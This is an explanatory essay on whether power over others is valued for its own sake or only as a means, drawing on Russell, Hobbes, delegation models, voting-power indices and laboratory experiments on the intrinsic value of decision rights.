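# Is power over others valued for its own sake or only as a means?

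## What does it mean to value power over others for its own sake?

Power over others is the ability to determine what happens to them. People seek it in governments, firms and families, and social scientists usually attribute this to a desire for money, safety, status, or the chance to change something the power-holder cares about. Philosophers and psychologists have long suspected that some people also want power for its own sake, even when it brings them nothing else. Economists have run experiments to test this since about 2013, but their results conflict, largely because it is unclear what participants are paying for.

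Take a woman in a laboratory who sees the following offer on her screen. She and a stranger will each go home with $12.30. For one dollar she can change that: she keeps $11.30 and names the stranger's payment herself, anything from nothing to $16.30. The stranger will never learn who she was, and nothing the stranger receives comes back to her. She pays the dollar. (The figures come from the Power Game, an experiment that Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, built around offers of this kind.)

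Someone who cared only about her own earnings would have refused, so she must have wanted something else. She may have wanted a particular outcome for the stranger. A generous person might willingly spend a dollar to type in $16.30, which gives the stranger four dollars more, and a spiteful person might spend it to type in zero, which destroys $12.30 of the stranger's money. Either person cares about where the money ends up and would be just as content if a computer had chosen the same amount. A related motive is what economists call warm glow, the good feeling a person gets from her own act of giving, whatever she thinks of the result. She might also want to look kind, to the experimenter or to herself.

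Or she may like making choices, whatever they are about. People can prefer an option just because it leads to further options, and in that case choosing from a long dessert menu would have appealed to her as much as choosing a stranger's pay. She may accept the offer out of boredom, if declining it leaves her with nothing to do. Or she may want the power itself, which means she wants to be the one who decides what the other person gets and doesn't much care what she decides.

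An experiment may be able to tell these motives apart because they lead to different behaviour in other situations. If she wants a particular outcome, she should pay the same dollar for a fixed pair of payments, $11.30 for her and $16.30 for the stranger. If she likes choosing, she should also pay to choose when her choice affects no one else. If she is bored, she should stop paying when declining leads to an equally absorbing task. If she wants power, she should turn down the fixed pair, because it costs her a dollar and gives her no more say than she had before.

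### Power, control and non-interference

"Power" has wider and narrower meanings, and the experiments use a narrow one. *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1938 book *Power*, defines it broadly as "the production of intended effects", so a gardener has power over her hedge. Russell treated power as a quantity, though one that observers can often compare only roughly. For example, if two artists both want to paint well and to be rich, and one achieves only the first goal and the other only the second, nobody can say which of them had more power.

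Political theorists have mostly wanted a more social definition of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* distinguishes power to do something from power over somebody, and gives two classic definitions of the latter. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can carry out her will despite resistance. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

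Neither statement quite fits the woman with the dollar. The stranger does not resist her, because he is a passive participant who makes no choice and receives what others decide. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, distinguish three things that writers have meant by power: a general capacity to bring about change, the ability to affect other people's outcomes, and the ability to impose an outcome where interests conflict. They study only the second, because they can isolate it. That seems reasonable, but an experiment on earnings cannot settle whether giving orders to people who have wills of their own appeals more or less than setting a passive stranger's earnings.

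Even in this narrow sense, power over others differs from control and non-interference. Pikulina and Tergiman use the example of a business owner. She has power over others because she determines her employees' outcomes through their wages and bonuses. She has control because she determines her own outcomes through decisions that affect her income. She also has non-interference, which several papers call autonomy or independence, because no other person determines her outcomes. If she sells the firm, takes a better-paid job in a larger company, and complains that she misses being in charge, she could equally be missing any of the three.

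Control and non-interference are different. If a lottery determines a person's income, she has no control over it, but no other person is interfering with her. Power can exist without either. An official on a fixed salary who decides which applicants receive grants has power over them, even though her choice does not affect her own pay and a superior sets that pay. Control and non-interference, according to Pikulina and Tergiman, concern the decision-maker's own life, whereas power concerns the lives of others.

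Real positions combine these things in decision rights. A decision right entitles its holder to make a given choice, which may affect the holder, other people, or both. Someone who pays to keep a decision right shows that she values at least one of the things it combines.

Power also comes in degrees. A manager who can set a bonus anywhere between zero and a month's salary has more discretion, or a wider range of outcomes to choose from, than one who must award either the standard bonus or none. The direction of the range may matter too, since a person who can only reduce what others get holds a different kind of power from one who can only add to it. *Allure of Power* (2025), an experimental paper, treats discretion as one appeal of power, separable from the appeal of the resulting distribution and the appeal of recognition. The study also counts how often people buy power and then leave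 it unused. This is possible because power is a capacity. A woman who pays a dollar to set a stranger's pay and then chooses $12.30, exactly what he would have received anyway, has still decided his pay.

### Wanting power as a means and as an end

A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it brings about, as a train ticket is for the journey. Philosophers contrast this with intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* introduces as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". The experiments address the more modest question of what people in fact want, whereas the philosophical debate is largely about which things really are good. When economists write of an "intrinsic" preference for power, they mean that a person wants power even when everything it brings about is held fixed. She shows this taste for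 power by giving something up for it.

A person can want power both as a means and for its own sake. Someone may run for mayor to get a bridge built and also enjoy deciding what the city builds. The question is whether she would still want power, even a little, if it stopped being useful to her.

Russell gave the distinction its best-known modern form. Like Thomas Hobbes three centuries earlier, he began with the usefulness of power. He argued that when a person cannot satisfy a desire at once, she wishes for the ability to satisfy it, and that this wish is already a love of power, whether the desire is good or bad. In *The Ethics of Power*, Russell (1938) observed that a man who loves his neighbour will want the power to make his neighbour happy, so condemning all love of power means condemning love of one's neighbour too.

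Russell then distinguished two kinds of people by which desire comes first. A man who wants power as a means first wants something else, and then wishes he were in a position to achieve it. A man who wants power as an end chooses his objective by how likely he is to secure it. In Russell's political example, one man enters public life because he wants certain measures enacted, while another adopts whichever programme looks most likely to bring him success.

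The illustration suggests testing politicians by whether they stay with a programme once it becomes hopeless. A man who entered politics for the measures may keep fighting for them from the back benches, while the one Russell describes as wanting "personal success" will look for a new programme. But changing programmes doesn't show that he wants power for itself. Success in politics comes with a salary, fame and a place in history, and he might want office as a means to any of these. The test identifies people with no attachment to the programme, a wider group than those who want power for itself.

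Russell thought the two motives could occur in the same person. Later in *The Ethics of Power* he remarks that love of power for its own sake "is sure to arise in the course of an active career". John Stuart Mill had already proposed that people come to want for itself a thing they first wanted as a means, which would explain how this love of power develops.

### Reading a preference from a choice

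Asking people whether they enjoy power is not much use, since few would admit it and many may not know. Economists therefore look at what people give up to get it. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most she will give up for it. To measure it, an experimenter makes the same offer at several prices. If a participant pays at 25 cents, 50 cents, 75 cents and a dollar, but declines at $1.25, her willingness to pay is at least $1.00 but less than $1.25. The measure is only as precise as the price steps, so with 25-cent steps the experimenter cannot distinguish a person who would pay a dime from one who would pay nothing.

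Willingness to pay for power can also be negative. Some people would rather not decide what a stranger gets, and will do it only for a bonus. Someone who turns down an extra 25 cents to avoid choosing shows an aversion to power of at least that amount.

A person is indifferent between two options when she would give up nothing to have one rather than the other. Experimenters cannot observe indifference in a single choice, because she has to pick an option even if she is indifferent, so they look for the point at which her choice switches. For example, she might choose repeatedly between giving two other people 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which varies from choice to choice. If she takes the equal split whenever the smaller amount is below 2,000 and the unequal split whenever it is above, her point of indifference is close to 2,000.

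That woman evidently cares what other people receive, although none of the money is hers. Economists call this having social preferences, a term that covers kindness, spite and a wish for equality. Social preferences are the main reason the dollar in the laboratory is hard to interpret. Her payment rules out pure self-interest, but a generous person, a spiteful person or a person with a taste for power might have made it.

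### The identification problem

A little notation makes the difficulty precise. Let *v(x)* be what it is worth to her, in dollars, that the stranger receives *x*. Let *d* be what it is worth to her to be the one who decides. If she declines the offer, the stranger gets $12.30. If she accepts, she picks some amount *x* and pays the price. The most she will pay is then

highest price = [*v(x)* − *v*(12.30)] + *d*

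The bracket is the instrumental value of her power, which is the improvement, as she sees it, in what the stranger receives. The last term is her taste for power. An experimenter who sees only the highest price she will pay observes the sum of the two. Economists call this an identification problem because many combinations of the two terms fit the data, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. The bracket can never be negative, because she is free to type in $12.30 herself, so anyone who treats the whole price as a taste for power will tend to overstate that taste.

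Outside the laboratory, power brings many more benefits, such as salary, prestige, protection from other people's decisions, and the prospect of a still better position. Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that surveys and observational methods usually measure the desire for power itself together with the desire for its benefits. A manager who takes a pay cut to run a bigger department might love power, or she might expect the move to help her become chief executive in five years.

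An experiment can remove most of this by fixing the decision-maker's own pay apart from the price of deciding, keeping her anonymous, and making sure that no one can reward or punish her afterwards. Her social preferences remain, and there are two main ways to deal with them. One is to let her choose only among outcomes she is indifferent between, so that the bracket is zero and any price she pays must come from *d*. The other is to measure the bracket separately, by offering her the same outcome without the choice. If she would pay $1.40 to choose the stranger's payment and 90 cents to have that same payment made without choosing it, the remaining 50 cents is the value of deciding.

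Someone who is indifferent between two payments to a stranger, but still pays to be the person who picks one, is paying for her role in the decision. She has power, in the sense of being able to produce results, because the stranger's earnings depend on her choice. The experimenter holds fixed how much those results matter to her, not the results themselves.

A more philosophical objection is that she wants a pleasant feeling, and power is only the means to it. By that standard, people would want nothing but pleasure for its own sake, and the distinction between ends and means would stop being useful for power or anything else. Pikulina and Tergiman count enjoying the act of deciding as a taste for power, which seems the sensible convention.

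The weakness of both methods is that *d* is a remainder, so it includes whatever the experimenter failed to remove. Boredom or a liking for menus will be mistaken for a taste for power unless the design deals with them. Gomez-Martinez and Herz acknowledge that errors in finding the point of indifference would also push their estimate upward, because choosing has instrumental value for a person who slightly prefers one of the two payments. They also caution that the formula above adds *d* to the other sources of value only for convenience. Their data can show that a person will pay to keep the decision, but not how the taste for it combines with everything else she wants.

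If an experiment avoids all these problems and some people still pay, their choices reveal that, at those stakes, they preferred deciding what happened to someone else to keeping the money. The result doesn't show whether power is good or whether they will use it well. Russell expected this preference to appear, but he thought love of power was beneficial only if it served some other end, and only if the desire for that end was so strong that power without it would not satisfy. The end also had to be broadly in harmony with the desires of the people it affected, and the means could not do more harm than the end was worth.

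Evidence that people value power for its own sake does not show that this motive is stronger than the instrumental one. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their study does not allow a comparison of the two. Its method removes the instrumental rewards, which leaves nothing to compare the taste for power against. A woman who pays a dollar to set a stranger's earnings may still have taken her management job for the salary.

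## What is power worth to someone who wants it only as a means?

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic instrumental account of power in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, he defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He counted strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and called riches, reputation and friends instrumental powers because people gain them through natural powers or luck and then use them to gain more. Power therefore tends to grow, and Hobbes compared it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

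Power over others is one of these means. Hobbes wrote that servants and friends are power because they are "strengths united". He thought the greatest human power is that of a state, which can use the combined powers of most of its people. He counted even a reputation for power as power, since it attracts people who need protection.

If power is only a means, a person with modest wants should stop seeking it once she has enough. But in the following chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributed to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. His main explanation was that people cannot be sure of keeping the power and means to live well that they have now unless they acquire more.

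Suppose a farmer wants nothing beyond her present harvest. Her full barn attracts thieves because, as Hobbes believed, riches that a person keeps to herself provoke envy and win her no defenders. So she spends some of her grain on friends and armed followers. Her neighbour sees the followers, fears an attack and hires more of his own, so she needs more too, although neither of them wants a bigger farm. Hobbes thought fear of oppression led people either to strike first or to seek safety in society, and in both cases they pursue more power than their own tastes would require.

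A lifetime spent accumulating power is therefore poor evidence of a love of power. Hobbes did leave room for such a love, since he wrote only that the cause of seeking more power is "not always" the hope of a more intense delight. He also wrote that once kings have made themselves safe at home by laws and abroad by wars, some come to desire fame from new conquests, others ease and sensual pleasure, and others admiration. The kings who turn to ease behave as the instrumental account predicts. Those who go on conquering are harder to classify, because they may want fame or may want to rule for its own sake.

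Hobbes's definition doesn't specify which future good a person wants. Computer scientists now have a similarly general formal definition, in which the power of a position is the average value an agent could attain from there across many possible goals.

### The value of a decision right

Hobbes also wrote that a man's worth is what others would give for the use of his power, which depends on how much they need it. A good general is worth more in war than in peace, while an honest judge is worth most in peacetime.

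Economists ask a similar question about decision rights: how much should a person pay to make a choice herself if someone else will otherwise make it? They answer it with expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much a person wants it, and expected utility is the average over the outcomes that might occur, each weighted by its probability. To someone who wants it only as a means,

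value of a decision right = expected utility if she chooses − expected utility if the other person chooses

Suppose a firm is choosing between two offices. One is worth $10 a day to an employee because it is near her home, and the other is worth nothing to her. She cares only about her average payoff, not about risk. If she has the right to decide, she chooses the nearer office and gets $10 a day. If a colleague decides, he picks that office with probability *q*, so she can expect 10*q* dollars a day. The right to decide is therefore worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars a day to her. If the colleague tosses a coin, she should pay up to $5 a day for the right. If he picks her office nine times in ten, she should pay no more than $1.

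The right is valuable when the options differ greatly and there is a real chance that the other person will choose badly from her point of view. He may do so without being hostile, for example because he doesn't know where she lives. If he is certain to choose what she would have chosen, *q* is 1 and the right is worth nothing, however much she cares about the outcome.

A person can also make mistakes. If she picks the better option only with probability *p*, the right to decide is worth 10(*p* − *q*), which is negative when the other person is more likely to choose correctly. For example, a patient may prefer to let her doctor choose a drug. Deciding also takes time and attention, which lowers the value of the right further. Someone who wants power only as a means will therefore sometimes pay to give up a decision.

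Now suppose both offices are worth $10 to her. She gets $10 whoever chooses, so the right to choose is worth 10 − 10 = 0, whatever the value of *q*. Someone who is indifferent between the options, and who wants power only as a means, should therefore give up nothing to be the one who picks. The experiments on the taste for power test this prediction.

An experimenter could also try to make power worth nothing as a means by pairing a participant with someone who has exactly the same preferences. This is less reliable than making her indifferent between the options, because it works only if she believes the other person will choose as she would. Indifference is easy to arrange for selfish people, who don't care which of two payments a stranger gets as long as their own pay stays the same, but harder for people with social preferences.

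### Keeping authority and giving it away

Inside firms, people with the right to make almost every decision leave many of them to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain when this is worthwhile, without assuming that anyone values power for its own sake. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Managers can have real authority without formal authority if, for example, a board of directors has the right to reject any plan they propose but approves nearly all of them because the directors know too little to do better.

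In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager, can carry out at most one of several projects. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would choose one at random. Each can put effort into investigating them. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability *e*. The principal's favourite project gives her a payoff of *B*. The agent's favourite gives her α*B* on average, where α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his preferences agree with hers. Her effort reduces her payoff by *g*(*E*).

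If she keeps formal authority and knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite and gets *B*. If only the agent knows them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, since α*B* is better than nothing. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

keeping authority: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

If she delegates, an agent who knows the payoffs picks his own favourite, even when she knows of one that would suit her better. Her knowledge counts only when he has none and takes her suggestion, so she gets

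delegating: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*)

With the efforts held fixed, the principal gains *Ee*(1 − α)*B* by keeping authority, so authority is worth nothing to the principal if α is 1. The formula has the same form as 10(1 − *q*) in the office example, with *B* as the stake and α in place of *q*. It also includes *Ee*, the probability that both parties know the payoffs, because authority makes a difference only then. Otherwise, an uninformed party follows an informed one.

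If efforts stayed fixed, she would never gain by delegating. But efforts change, because a manager has less reason to investigate when his boss can overrule him. In an illustrative case, *B* is $100,000, α is 0.8, *E* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.4. Before the cost of her effort, the principal can expect $66,000 if she keeps authority and $62,000 if she delegates and nobody's effort changes. But if the manager responds to his independence by doubling *e* to 0.8, and she lets *E* fall to 0.3, she can expect $70,000 from delegating while working less.

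A promise not to interfere might not produce the same result. Once she knew of a project she liked better, she would be tempted to break her promise, and the manager would expect this. (Aghion and Tirole add that she can earn a reputation for leaving him alone if they deal with each other repeatedly.) In the basic model, she can't buy his effort with a bonus either, because he is so averse to risk that he works for a fixed wage. He is motivated by a private benefit *b*, which he gets if his favourite project goes ahead.

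Delegation can also let the principal pay a lower wage. With efforts fixed, formal authority is worth *Ee*(1 − β)*b* to the agent, where β is the fraction of *b* that he gets on average from the principal's favourite project. Aghion and Tirole therefore compare (1 − β)*b* with (1 − α)*B*, which they describe as the parties' relative willingness to pay for authority. An employer who lets her staff choose their own clothes and hairstyles can pay them less, because the choice matters little to her and a good deal to them. She will usually keep decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, because a division manager's favourite option may be a poor one for everybody else.

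A boss may therefore keep a decision or delegate it to protect her profits. To tell from her behaviour whether she values power for its own sake, an observer would have to know how well her subordinates' preferences match hers and how much harder they would work if she let them decide.

Ownership is another source of decision rights. Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990), whose work Aghion and Tirole build on, start from the fact that contracts cannot cover every situation. When a contract does not cover a situation, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. If a baker develops recipes for someone else's oven, the owner can demand a share of her profits by threatening to take the oven away. Because she expects this, she puts less work into the recipes. If she buys the oven, she can keep more of what her work earns, so control of it is worth money to her even if she takes no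 pleasure in owning or commanding anything.

### What a vote is worth

Committee members share a decision right, and the value of a member's vote depends on how often it changes the result. The number of votes she holds can be a bad guide to this. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a famous example in which three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a measure needs 51 to pass. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with 1, because each can pass a measure only with the support of the member with 50.

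The best-known way to check this is the index that the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members back a measure one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total to the quota. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. With three members there are six orders.

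| Order of support | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 50, **99**, 100 | Ben |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | 50, **51**, 100 | Cal |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 49, **99**, 100 | Ann |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 49, 50, **100** | Ann |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 1, **51**, 100 | Ann |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 1, 50, **100** | Ann |

Ann is pivotal in four of the six orders, so her index is 2/3. Ben and Cal are each pivotal once and get 1/6. Ben's other 48 votes add nothing to his power, because he, like Cal, needs Ann to pass a measure.

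Scholars have disagreed about what kind of power the index measures. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, argue that scholars confused two ideas for decades. One is influence, a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The other is a member's expected share of a fixed prize, which the winning side divides among its members. Influence matters to people who care about policy, and a share of the prize matters to people who seek office and its rewards.

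The Shapley-Shubik index came from the theory of bargaining over a prize. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist William Riker described it as a member's chance of being the last to join a coalition just large enough to win. This position is attractive if there are spoils to divide, because the others cannot win without her and she can demand a good share.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, had measured influence earlier, in a 1946 paper that most later writers overlooked. He supposed that each member votes yes or no by tossing a coin, and asked how often a member could reverse the result by changing her vote. Ann can do so unless Ben and Cal both vote no, so her probability is 3/4. Ben can do so only when Ann votes yes and Cal votes no, so his probability is 1/4, and Cal's is the same.

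These numbers resemble the index, but a member's influence can change while their expected share of a prize stays the same. In a committee of three equal members, each can expect a third of any prize whether the rule is majority or unanimity. But each member can change the result half the time under majority rule and only a quarter of the time under unanimity, which matters to anyone who cares about policy.

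Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the prize interpretation suits most votes. They cite the sociologist James Coleman, who objected in 1971 that a legislature usually decides whether to take some action, and the consequences of that action are not spoils for the winners to split. A law on air pollution, for example, also applies to those who voted against it. The prize interpretation also assumes that members make binding deals beforehand, but a secret ballot leaves no way to check whether they kept them. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover 2004) quotes Shapley's description of the prize, "the acquisition of power is the payoff." In the theory, this payoff is a fixed quantity to divide up, like money, and the calculation doesn't depend on why the winners want it, so the phrase doesn't imply a taste for power.

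Penrose's measure is directly linked to the value of a decision right. Felsenthal and Machover imagine someone who will gain £1 million if a committee passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it does not, and who knows nothing about how the members will vote. A member offers to sell her his vote. The most she should pay, in millions of pounds, equals the probability that he can change the result. She should pay up to £750,000 for Ann's vote, but no more than £250,000 for either Ben's or Cal's.

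With random voting, the proposal passes three times in eight, so before buying anything she can expect to lose £250,000. If she buys Ann's vote and casts it in favour, the proposal passes three times in four and she can expect to gain £500,000. Ann's vote is therefore worth £750,000 to her. If the proposal did not affect her and she had no opinion on it, the vote would give her just as much influence over the result but would be worth nothing to her. The experiments depend on this difference between how much power someone has and how much it is worth as a means.

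A person can also get what she wants without any power. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, and under the main voting rule its vote could not change the result, however the other countries voted. If every country had decided its vote by tossing a coin, Luxembourg would still have got the result it voted for half the time. Penrose's measure excludes this luck, so Luxembourg's score is zero.

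### Measuring power over a person

Voting indices apply where a rule fixes how individual choices produce a result, but most power over others involves no such rule. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, minus the probability that B does it without A's attempt. If an employee would work on a Saturday with probability 0.1 when left to himself and 0.7 when his manager asks, the manager's power over him in this matter is 0.6.

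Dahl's measure includes only the effects of power. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, the economist and game theorist John Harsanyi (1962) argued that it should also include costs. Suppose one manager gets the increase from 0.1 to 0.7 by offering a $300 bonus, and another gets it by asking politely. Both have the same effect, but most people would say the second manager has more power. Harsanyi therefore counted what it costs A to acquire and use her power. He also counted what it would cost B to refuse, which he treated as the strength of A's power. An employee who would lose his job by refusing is under stronger power than one who would lose a little goodwill, even if both are equally likely to turn up on Saturday. In *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations*, Harsanyi (1962) extended his measures of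 the amount and strength of power to groups of any size whose members have power over one another.

Someone who wants power only as a means would weigh these costs against the benefits. If the manager gains $250 from the Saturday shift, power that costs $300 to use is not worth using. A manager who kept using it every week would need another motive.

Harsanyi treated a high cost to A as a sign that her power is limited, but experiments on the taste for power use costs differently. In these experiments, a participant might be charged a dollar to set a stranger's earnings. Her power is the same at every price, so the experimenter takes a high payment as a sign of how much she wants it. The strength of power plays no role, because the stranger cannot refuse.

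### Where a taste for power would enter

In all of these models, people care about what happens and are indifferent to who brought it about, so they don't value power for its own sake. Aghion and Tirole's principal would be just as content if her manager happened to pick the project she would have picked herself.

The agent's private benefit *b* is a reward for the outcome, because he receives it whenever his favourite project goes ahead, even if the principal chose it. Aghion and Tirole say it may include perks, new skills and a chance to show ability, minus the trouble of carrying out the project, and they take its size as given. To include a taste for power, one would have to add a separate amount, the *d* of the laboratory example, to the payoff of whoever makes the decision.

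With that addition, the principal in the numerical example might refuse to delegate. Delegating would earn her another $4,000 and save her some effort, but she would keep the decision if being in charge were worth more to her than both together. An observer who saw her refuse could not tell whether she valued being in charge for its own sake, believed the manager's preferences were further from hers than α = 0.8 implies, or doubted that he would work harder.

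To model such behaviour, economists often add a private benefit of control, which is anything, financial or otherwise, that the holder of a controlling position enjoys and does not share with others. They have tried to estimate how large these benefits are, but a dollar estimate doesn't show whether they consist of jobs for relatives, social invitations, or the pleasure of giving orders. Because the size of the benefit can be chosen to fit the behaviour, the model can match almost any reluctance to give up control, so reluctance alone cannot show whether the motive is instrumental. Instrumental and intrinsic explanations make different predictions only when the instrumental value of a decision is known, and that value is easiest to know when it is zero.

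## When people pay to keep a decision, is power over others the reason?

In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants played a game in which a principal could keep authority over a decision or delegate it to an agent. Principals often kept it when delegating would have earned them more, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model delegates whenever she gains by doing so. Participants were reluctant to delegate even when the agent's interests were close to their own, which is when authority should be least useful as a means.

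Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar reluctance with a quiz. Participants could bet on their own answer to one question or on a partner's answer to another, and they also stated how likely each answer was to be correct. If the prize is $10 and a participant gives herself a 60% chance and her partner a 70% chance, she can expect $6 from betting on herself and $7 from betting on her partner. Participants bet on themselves more often than their stated probabilities justified, so on average they gave up money to make their earnings depend on themselves.

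Power over others cannot explain those bets. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) point out in *Decision Rights* that the bettor does not choose whether to influence her partner's pay, and that he answers without knowing whether she has bet on him. She may want control over her own earnings, or she may dislike having them depend on someone else.

The principals' behaviour is harder to interpret because a principal who kept her authority had power over the agent's earnings, control over her own, and protection from the agent's decisions. She may also have kept it for instrumental reasons, such as a dislike of risk or doubts about the agent's effort.

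### A price for the right itself

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment in Zurich that measured what authority is worth to a principal beyond its usefulness. The experimenters did not need to know most of what this would seem to require, such as what she expected the agent to do, how she felt about risk, and how much she cared about his pay. Participants first played a delegation game, then valued a series of lotteries. The experimenters had built these lotteries from each principal's own choices in the game, without telling her.

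Each principal played ten versions of the game, each time with a different agent. One version had these payoffs, in points:

| Result | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's favourite project succeeds | 220 | 190 |
| Agent's favourite project succeeds | 190 | 220 |
| Project fails | 100 | 100 |

Whoever holds the decision right picks the project and an effort level, *E*, from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that person pays for the effort, which costs 0.01*E*² points, so an effort of 50 costs 25 points and an effort of 60 costs 36.

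The principal starts with the right to decide and names the lowest effort at which she would give it to the agent. The agent has already committed to an effort level, which she cannot see. If it reaches her minimum, he gets the right. Otherwise she keeps it, and the project and effort she chose for this case take effect.

Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she is indifferent between deciding and delegating. Suppose that effort is 45, and she prefers to delegate at any higher effort. If she names 60 and the agent has committed to 50, she keeps a decision she would rather have delegated. If she names 30 and he has committed to 35, she delegates a decision she would rather have kept. Naming 45 avoids both mistakes whatever she expects of him, so the experimenters don't need to know her expectations.

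A selfish principal who doesn't mind risk, and who wants the right only as a means, would name 40. If she keeps the right, her best effort is 60, and she can expect

keeping: 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points

If she delegates to an agent who tries at 40, she has no costs but gets his favourite project instead of hers:

delegating: 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points

Another principal would also put in an effort of 60 herself, but refuses to delegate to an agent whose effort is below 60. If the agent's effort is exactly 60, delegating would bring her 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154 points on average. She is indifferent between 154 points with the agent in charge and 136 points with herself in charge, so being in charge seems to be worth 18 points to her.

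The principal may also care about risk or about what the agent earns, and either could affect the minimum she names. The experiment therefore has a second part, in which her choices in each game define two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and probabilities that she and the agent would face if she kept the right. In the example, it gives her 184 points with probability 0.6 and 64 with probability 0.4. The delegation lottery has the payoffs and probabilities they would face if the agent put in exactly the minimum effort she named and picked his own favourite project. It gives her 190 points with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Both lotteries also determine what another participant earns, as her choices in the game did.

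For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept in its place, which economists call its certainty equivalent. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the computer then draws a payment at random. If it is at least as high as the figure she stated, she gets the payment; otherwise she plays the lottery. She values 20 lotteries in random order, two from each game, and sees no mention of principals, agents or delegation on her screen.

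In the game, she was indifferent between deciding and delegating at her chosen minimum. If the right had no value of its own, she should therefore value the two lotteries equally when they appear without it. If she values the delegation lottery more, the right must have made up the difference:

value of the right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

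On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. The difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%, and the average was positive in all ten games. When Bartling and colleagues compared average payoffs instead of certainty equivalents, the gap was 7.1%. Risk aversion probably explains part of the difference between these figures. The payoffs from success and failure differ more when the principal gets her own favourite project, so people who dislike risk discount the control lottery more.

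### What the price responds to

In five of the ten games, all payoffs and costs were twice as high as in the other five, and the right to decide was worth about twice as much, an increase of 18.6 points, or a little over one Swiss franc. This suggests that the value people place on deciding grows with the stakes rather than staying at a small fixed sum, so economists cannot ignore it when studying large decisions. But the experiment involved only a few francs, and the result may not hold for stakes as large as the control of a company.

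The games also differed in how much the principal and agent disagreed about the projects. In two of them, they had nothing to disagree about because each person earned the same from either project. Many political scientists, including Dahl, have thought that power over someone requires a conflict of interests. The principals valued the right to decide least in the games with the sharpest conflict. If they had enjoyed imposing their will on a person who wanted something else, they should have valued it most in those games. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that also serves someone else.

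This finding counts against a taste for getting one's way over opposition, but not against a taste for power in the narrower sense, because the principal still determined what the agent was likely to earn when their interests coincided. In one game without conflict, each received 260 points if the project succeeded and 100 if it failed, and the principal's effort set the probability of success.

Boredom isn't a likely explanation either. A principal chose a project and an effort level before she learned who would hold the decision right, so she had the same things to do whether she delegated or not. If she valued the right, it was because she wanted her choices to take effect.

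Bartling and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Some people think they have better luck when they throw the dice themselves, but 91% of the principals would pay nothing to do so. Principals might also have put in little effort to punish agents who missed the minimum, which would make the control lottery look bad. Missing a low minimum is worse behavior than missing a high one, so punishment should produce the largest gaps where minimums were low. But the gaps were larger where minimums were high.

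Evidence conflicts on whether people hold on to authority because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In a lecture on the earlier delegation study, Fehr (2010) reported that loss-averse participants were more likely to hold on to authority and suggested that loss aversion was a key reason. Bartling and colleagues found no correlation between loss aversion and the value of the right. They also point out that people must already value something before they can experience giving it up as a loss. Loss aversion could therefore increase the value of a right but could not fully explain it.

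Mistakes are a more serious worry. The game is complicated, and if a principal names too high a minimum because she has misunderstood it, the method counts her error as a preference for keeping the decision. The experimenters showed each principal the consequences of keeping and delegating side by side, and let her revise her choices. Across games, the minimums people named rose by an average of 0.74 points for each one-point rise in the minimum that a selfish, risk-neutral principal should name. So the participants understood what made delegation more or less attractive, but they could still have had a general tendency to ask too much of the agent.

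An experiment with teams gives some reason to take this seriously. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the procedure with 210 participants in Cologne. Individuals valued the delegation lotteries 17.0% more than the control lotteries, almost exactly the Zurich result. In other sessions, two people shared the role of principal and had to agree on every choice, discussing it by chat. These teams valued the delegation lotteries 17.6% more.

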